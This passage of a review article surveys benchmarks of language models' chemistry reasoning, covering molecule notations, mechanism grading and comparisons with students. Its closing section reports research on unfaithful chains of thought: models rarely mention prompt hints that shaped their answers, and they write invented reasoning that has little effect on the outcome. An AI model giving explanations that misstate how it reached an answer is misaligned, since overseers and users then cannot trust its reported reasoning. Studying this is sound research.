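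Runcie and colleagues concluded that reasoning models can now "think" about molecular structure, whereas earlier models could only talk about molecules superficially. They based this partly on chains of thought that resembled a chemist's reasoning, although a written chain may not show how a model reached its answer. The scores support the more limited conclusion that the models could work out a good deal about a molecule, even from an unfamiliar string, but made too many mistakes for a chemist to rely on them.

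### GPT-5 and the difference between reading and writing

Runcie reran ChemIQ when GPT-5 came out and described the results in *GPT-5 achieves state-of-the-art chemical intelligence* (2025). GPT-5 scored 70% overall and made only one mistake on the 108 shortest-path questions, half of which used randomized strings. The gap between the two kinds of string had therefore almost disappeared on this task within months. But GPT-5 solved only three of the 50 drug-sized NMR problems, no more than o3-mini.

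A follow-up study, *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models* (Runcie, Imrie and Deane, 2026), helps explain why a model that reads SMILES so well can still fail at other tasks. It introduced MolJSON, a notation that lists a molecule's atoms and bonds, and tested GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting with molecules added to the PubChem database after the model's release. The table shows how often GPT-5 converted a molecule correctly from one notation to another.

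| From | To | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| SMILES | MolJSON | 92.3% |
| SMILES | IUPAC name | 43.5% |
| IUPAC name | MolJSON | 71.0% |
| IUPAC name | SMILES | 43.7% |

To list the bonds correctly, GPT-5 had to resolve every branch and ring closure in the SMILES string. It must therefore have been able to read most of the strings, and many of its naming errors probably came from writing the name. A low naming score is weaker evidence that a model misread the structure than it seemed in 2023.

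Guo and colleagues suspected that SELFIES gave worse results than SMILES because less of it appeared in models' training data. MolJSON was new, so even less of it would have appeared there, but it gave better results than SMILES. On a version of the shortest-path task, GPT-5 scored 98.5% with MolJSON and 92.2% with SMILES, and wrote about half as much with MolJSON. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from reconstructing the bonds from a string, even when the notation is familiar.

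The performance of smaller models still depends heavily on the notation used for molecules. *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (Raja, Morris and Chai, 2026) compared nine notations on 16 models, including GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of the models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. No notation was best for every task. Canonical SMILES was among the best for 66 combinations of model and task, compared with 38 for randomized SMILES.

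### Tests of other models

*MolecularIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 open-weight models on 5,111 questions, so its results don't cover GPT-5, Gemini or Claude. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B on its high reasoning setting, scored 47.5%. On the low setting, it scored 15.9%, according to the *MolecularIQ Leaderboard*. This gap agrees with ChemIQ's finding that more reasoning helps.

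To test whether a model that counts a feature correctly has actually found it in the molecule, the group paired most counting questions with one about which atoms were involved. GPT-OSS 120B scored 46.8% on counting and 42.5% on identifying the atoms. If it had mostly guessed the counts, the second score should have been far lower.

But all ten leading models did worse when the group rewrote the SMILES strings. One change renumbered the ring closures, which would turn cyclohexane's C1CCCCC1 into C8CCCCC8. This keeps the atoms in the same order and adds no extra step, whereas randomized strings may be harder to follow. The lower scores are therefore better evidence than ChemIQ's that models rely on familiar patterns, at least for the open-weight models in this study.

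Cai, Bai and colleagues tested whether models including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 could translate between molecules and plain English. Georgia Tech's *AI Falls Short on 'Simple' Chemistry Tasks, New Study Finds* describes their benchmark, MolLangBench, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. GPT-5 did best, but it was again much better at reading structures than at writing them, scoring 86.2% on recognizing features of a structure and 43% on generating a molecule from a description.

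The university called these tasks "intuitively simple" for humans, which is somewhat misleading for the generation tasks. In a follow-up, *MolLangData* (Cai, He and colleagues, 2026), experts used drawing software to reconstruct molecules from similar descriptions and took almost 12 minutes per molecule on average. The group also tested newer models on MolLangBench's core set of 200 generation problems. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 75%, and Claude Fable 5 solved 92% of the 196 it did not refuse.

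Cai and colleagues noted that models still handle structures very differently from chemists. Even the models that used the fewest tokens wrote around 1,000 per molecule, mostly listing atoms and applying the rules of SMILES, whereas a chemist usually recognizes a structure and draws it directly. This difference doesn't make the models' answers less correct.

### ether0, a reasoning model for chemistry

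General reasoning models learn mostly from problems outside chemistry, in fields such as mathematics and programming. In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-Small, a fairly small non-reasoning model, on 640,730 chemistry problems to produce ether0. Andrew White, who had tested GPT-4 and whose group had called language models incapable of reasoning, is a co-author.

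Like Wang and colleagues, Narayanan and colleagues wrote that GPQA Diamond and most other chemistry tests of leading reasoning models measure knowledge. DeepSeek R1 succeeded less than 1% of the time on many of their own tasks. ether0 beat general models such as o1 and Claude on every type of open-answer question, such as predicting a reaction's product. On multiple-choice questions, it scored 50.1%, about level with o1's 52.2%. But ether0 had been trained extensively on these types of problem, so its lead doesn't show that general models are poor at reasoning about chemistry.

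In another experiment, which is more informative about reasoning, they trained a second version of the model on the same answers with the reasoning removed, and it did worse on most tasks. Unlike the ChemIQ comparison of reasoning budgets, this experiment varied the training. Reasoning helped a lot when the model had to propose a molecule with a given formula, but made no clear difference when it had to complete a partial SMILES string.

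ether0's skills did not carry over well to new kinds of question. It scored 6.5% on MolecularIQ, below the 8.3% of the Mistral-Small model it started from. Format may explain part of this, because the answer to every training problem was a molecule or a reaction, and ether0 got only 3.2% of the counting questions right. It did better when it had to generate molecules, with 17.5% compared with Mistral-Small's 14.1%. GPT-OSS 120B, a general reasoning model, scored 53.7% on the same questions.

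## Tests that grade the steps of an answer

ChemBench, GPQA and ChemIQ score only final answers, so a chemist can't judge from even a nearly perfect result whether she can rely on a model's explanation. She may need that explanation to adapt a reaction or work out why it failed. Several groups have tried to grade the steps as well as the answer.

Many of their questions are about reaction mechanisms, the sequences of elementary steps that turn starting materials into products. Each step breaks or forms particular bonds. For example, benzene and chloroethane react in the presence of aluminium chloride to give ethylbenzene. In the usual textbook account, aluminium chloride first pulls the chlorine off chloroethane, leaving an ethyl cation, a positively charged fragment with two carbon atoms. The benzene ring attacks this cation and then loses a proton.

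A figure in *Beyond Chemical QA*, by Li, Cao and colleagues, shows a worked answer to this problem that gives the right product but names a methyl cation as the intermediate. A methyl cation has only one carbon atom, so it would produce toluene. The answer doesn't follow from the steps, but a test that checked only the product would mark it correct. The figure was meant to illustrate good step-by-step reasoning, so such errors are evidently easy to miss.

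### How oMeBench scores a mechanism

In *oMeBench*, Xu and Zhang (2025) tested models on 196 reactions totaling 858 steps, and later added results for newer models. The prompt contains the starting materials, the conditions and the product. For each step, the model has to write the resulting structure as a SMILES string and choose a label, such as "nucleophilic addition", from a fixed list. A program then matches the model's steps to the reference steps, so that one missing step doesn't misalign all the later ones.

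The validity score is the percentage of the model's SMILES strings that software can read as molecules, even if they are the wrong molecules. The total score gives credit for a step only if both the label and the structure match the reference exactly. The partial score also gives some credit for a similar structure if the label is right and the similarity is at least 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Harder steps count for more. In one four-step reaction, closing a ring is worth 57% of the marks and the final proton transfer 8%.

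| Model | Validity | Partial | Total | Total, easy | Total, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.2 | 51.3 | 47.6 | 71.5 | 32.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2 | 48.2 | 42.6 | 59.6 | 25.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98.0 | 45.2 | 41.4 | 60.7 | 22.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.2 | 33.6 | 29.1 | 37.7 | 11.1 |

The best models now rarely write an unreadable string, but they earn less than half of the marks for exact steps. Partial credit adds only about four to six points, so most of the lost marks come from wrong labels, missing steps or structures that are far from correct.

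Scores have still risen substantially since GPT-4o, which had a partial score of 5.4, compared with 28.1 for o3, 29.1 for GPT-5 and 48.2 for GPT-5.5. GPT-4o's low score is harder to attribute to an answer-only format here than on ChemIQ, because the required output is itself a list of steps. Xu and Zhang also found that asking models to explain their reasoning before answering did not measurably improve their performance.

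### Better products without better steps

The benchmark ChemCoTBench (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tests models on predicting both a reaction's product and its steps, so the two can be compared directly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three tasks. In the last task, the model chooses the most plausible mechanism from several options.

| Model | Main product | Next intermediate | Choice of mechanism |
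|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28 | 12 | 43 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 18 | 49 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 36 | 20 | 45 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 48 | 15 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 58 | 62 |

On products, the reasoning model o3-mini beat a non-reasoning model from the same company by 24 points, and R1 beat the non-reasoning V3 by 12. On intermediates, o3-mini gained only six points and R1 did slightly worse than V3. The mechanism questions cover only about 100 reactions, so small differences mean little, but improvement on products clearly didn't bring a similar improvement on intermediates. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better on both, so the weakness isn't common to all reasoning models.

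Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to States*, built a second version with 5,620 questions. The model fills in a template of intermediate steps, and a program checks them with fixed chemical rules. When eight models judged whether two SMILES strings described the same molecule, they were right 86.9% of the time on average, but every step matched the reference only 29.9% of the time. Guessing would give the right answer to half of these yes-or-no questions, which helps explain how models could do so well with faulty steps.

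The program also ran checks that need no reference, such as whether a structure is valid or a ring count is right. The models passed all of these only about 30% of the time, so most of the failures were not just a matter of taking different steps from the reference. The four models that ran in reasoning mode scored only slightly higher on the steps than the other four, averaging 31% compared with 29%.

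The objection is stronger for another task, ranking reaction conditions. The models' steps passed the reference-free checks 99.4% of the time but matched the reference only 11.6% of the time. The models may have judged the conditions poorly, but this result can't show that they broke any rule of chemistry.

### Comparisons with chemistry students

SUPERChem, a set of 500 questions from Peking University, compares models with humans and also measures reasoning. Nearly 100 staff and students prepared the questions from unpublished exams and adapted research papers, to make memorized answers less useful. GPT-5 on its high setting scored 38.5%, while second-year chemistry students at the university scored 40.3% without books. The difference is too small to rank one above the other. Models compare much less favorably with humans here than in ChemBench.

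Each SUPERChem question comes with an expert solution divided into checkpoints. Reasoning Path Fidelity measures how closely a model's chain of thought follows them. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on both accuracy and fidelity. DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode had similar accuracy but lower fidelity, which SUPERChem interprets as a sign of shortcuts. The model may instead have used sound methods that weren't in the expert solutions. The first checkpoint that a model missed was most often about a product's structure, a mechanism, or how a molecule's structure affects its activity.

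Hu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *ChemInsight*, took another approach, which was to ask linked questions. Their 203 questions form 50 bundles, mostly in organic chemistry, and the questions in a bundle get progressively harder. The scope score is the percentage of all available points that a model earns, averaged over eight attempts. The depth score rewards a model for getting through most of a bundle, and it counts only the 23 bundles whose questions are most closely connected. For each of these,

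depth points = 2 × scope points × sin³(πω/2),

where ω is the fraction of the bundle that the model completes. A model that completes a six-point bundle earns 12 depth points. If it earns three of the six points and so completes half, it gets only 2.1.

Gemini 3 Pro scored highest among the models, with 27.8% for scope and 10.7% for depth, followed by GPT-5 with 21.5% and 6.9%. Chemistry majors at leading universities, whom Hu and colleagues call human experts, scored 36.3% for scope. Depth has added little information so far, since it mostly rises and falls with scope. Depth scores are also lower than they should be, because Hu and colleagues divide the depth points by 524, twice the points in all 50 bundles. By their definition, even a perfect model would fall short of 100%.

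The other eight models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, V3.1, V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale, Qwen3-235B, Ring-1T and Ling-1T. All but DeepSeek V3.1 and Ling-1T ran in reasoning mode. The paper dates from November 2026, but the newest model in it is a year older. It includes no Claude models and none of the strongest models of late 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what a chemist could get from the best model today.

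ChemInsight also suggests that not all of the low scores come from poor reasoning. Models scored about equally well on questions answered in words or a chemical formula, and differences on questions that required SMILES accounted for about 82% of the variation in overall scores. On questions that asked only for the SMILES string of a compound with a common name, accuracy ranged from 29.4% to 56.6%. As the MolJSON study showed for GPT-5, a model can understand a structure and still fail to write it as SMILES. In a multi-step problem, that failure looks the same as a mistake in the chemistry.

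### Where graders go wrong

Chemists can describe a valid mechanism in more or less detail, and they often leave out obvious steps such as proton transfers. A program that compares two lists of steps can easily count these differences as errors. *Learning Mechanistic Reasoning for Chemical Reactions with Large Language Models* (Dang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with a small model trained on mechanisms. The model got 59% of the key intermediates right, but it matched fewer whole pathways exactly than the untrained model did because it wrote too many steps. The paper's benchmark, FukuyamaBench, therefore checks only key intermediates and merges trivial proton transfers. The paper also reports many incorrect SMILES strings in the original ChemCoTBench, including one with an extra hydrogen on a phosphorus atom.

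Language models that grade written answers can also penalize correct ones. ChemInsight instructs its grader to give zero if an answer introduces a concept that neither the question nor the reference suggests, even if the concept is chemically true. This discourages padding, but a model can lose every mark for a correct explanation that takes a different approach. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their grader may treat unusual but correct reasoning unfairly.

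According to *ScienceArena* (2026), human experts who marked models' answers to chemistry olympiad problems gave no credit for naming the right family of reactions if the structure was wrong. But they could give partial credit for later steps that followed consistently from an earlier, clearly drawn mistake. oMeBench's total score doesn't give this credit. If a model puts a group on the wrong atom in step two and carries the error through to step five, it loses the marks for every structure that contains the error.

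### Does the chain of thought show how the model got its answer?

Grading the steps tells us about the model's reasoning only if the written steps contributed to the answer. Runcie and colleagues found the reasoning on ChemIQ problems similar to a chemist's. On one NMR problem, o3-mini suggested that a signal came from a carboxylic acid, rejected the idea because it didn't fit the molecular formula, and rechecked its final structure. On a reaction problem, it wrote a wrong name for a molecule but soon corrected it. Such detours seem unlikely if the model had simply recalled the answer, though it may also have learned that good solutions tend to contain them.

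Runcie and colleagues cautioned that a model's written reasoning may not describe how it reached its answer. They could read the full chain of thought only for DeepSeek R1, because the other companies provided filtered summaries. In their longest example, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved a molecule with 25 atoms. The published excerpt contains a correct name for the molecule, followed by a SMILES string with unclosed rings, but the final answer is right, so some of the work evidently happened outside the excerpt.

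Research outside chemistry gives further reason for caution. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites cases in which models reached correct answers despite errors in their written steps. Reasoning models seem to be more faithful than non-reasoning ones, but when a hint in the prompt influenced their answer, they mentioned it less than 20% of the time, according to work cited in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. ChemIQ's harder questions may well require written reasoning, since scores rose so much with the reasoning budget.

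Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on chemistry in *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*. They tested four small open models, including ether0, and used software to check claims about functional groups, the clusters of atoms that largely determine how a molecule reacts. One model, Chem-R, wrote exactly the right molecule for 41% of descriptions. In about 31% of these correct responses, the chain of thought mentioned a functional group that appeared neither in the question nor in any of the answers. This was about as common when the answer was wrong.

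They then edited Chem-R's chains of thought to see what the answers depended on. Replacing the functional groups in the reasoning with wrong ones made only 5% of the correct answers wrong, compared with 41% when they made a similar change to the question. But swapping in the whole chain of thought from another problem changed about 30%. Partial SMILES strings the model had drafted also mattered more than its remarks about functional groups. The model seems to have used the text partly as scratch paper, while much of the explanation had little effect on the answer.

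Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers did not reduce the inventions, which made up 22.1% of Chem-R's claims before this training and 22.6% after it. Withholding the reward from correct answers that contained invented groups cut the share to 4.3% with no measurable loss of accuracy. These models are far smaller than GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, so the percentages may not apply to them. The larger models could still have the same training problem, because rewarding only the final answer does little to keep any model's explanation accurate.

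### Are multi-step answers still unreliable?

In 2023, OpenAI's testers noticed that GPT-4's longer answers contained more inaccuracies. Xu and Zhang found a similar pattern in mechanisms, where scores fell steadily as the number of steps increased. When a mechanism had more than five steps, models often left out intermediates or rearrangements. Of the errors the team classified for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 20.8% were skipped steps and 35.4% were invalid or inconsistent structures.

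If its errors were independent, a model would have to get about 87% of steps right to complete half of all five-step mechanisms without a mistake. GPT-5.5 chose the right label for only 67% of the reference steps, and that figure doesn't count errors in the structures. Errors probably cluster in difficult reactions, so GPT-5.5 may complete more mechanisms than this calculation suggests. Some of the labels marked wrong may also be defensible. Still, a chemist should not expect every step of a long mechanism from GPT-5.5 to be right, and would have to check each intermediate even when the product is correct.
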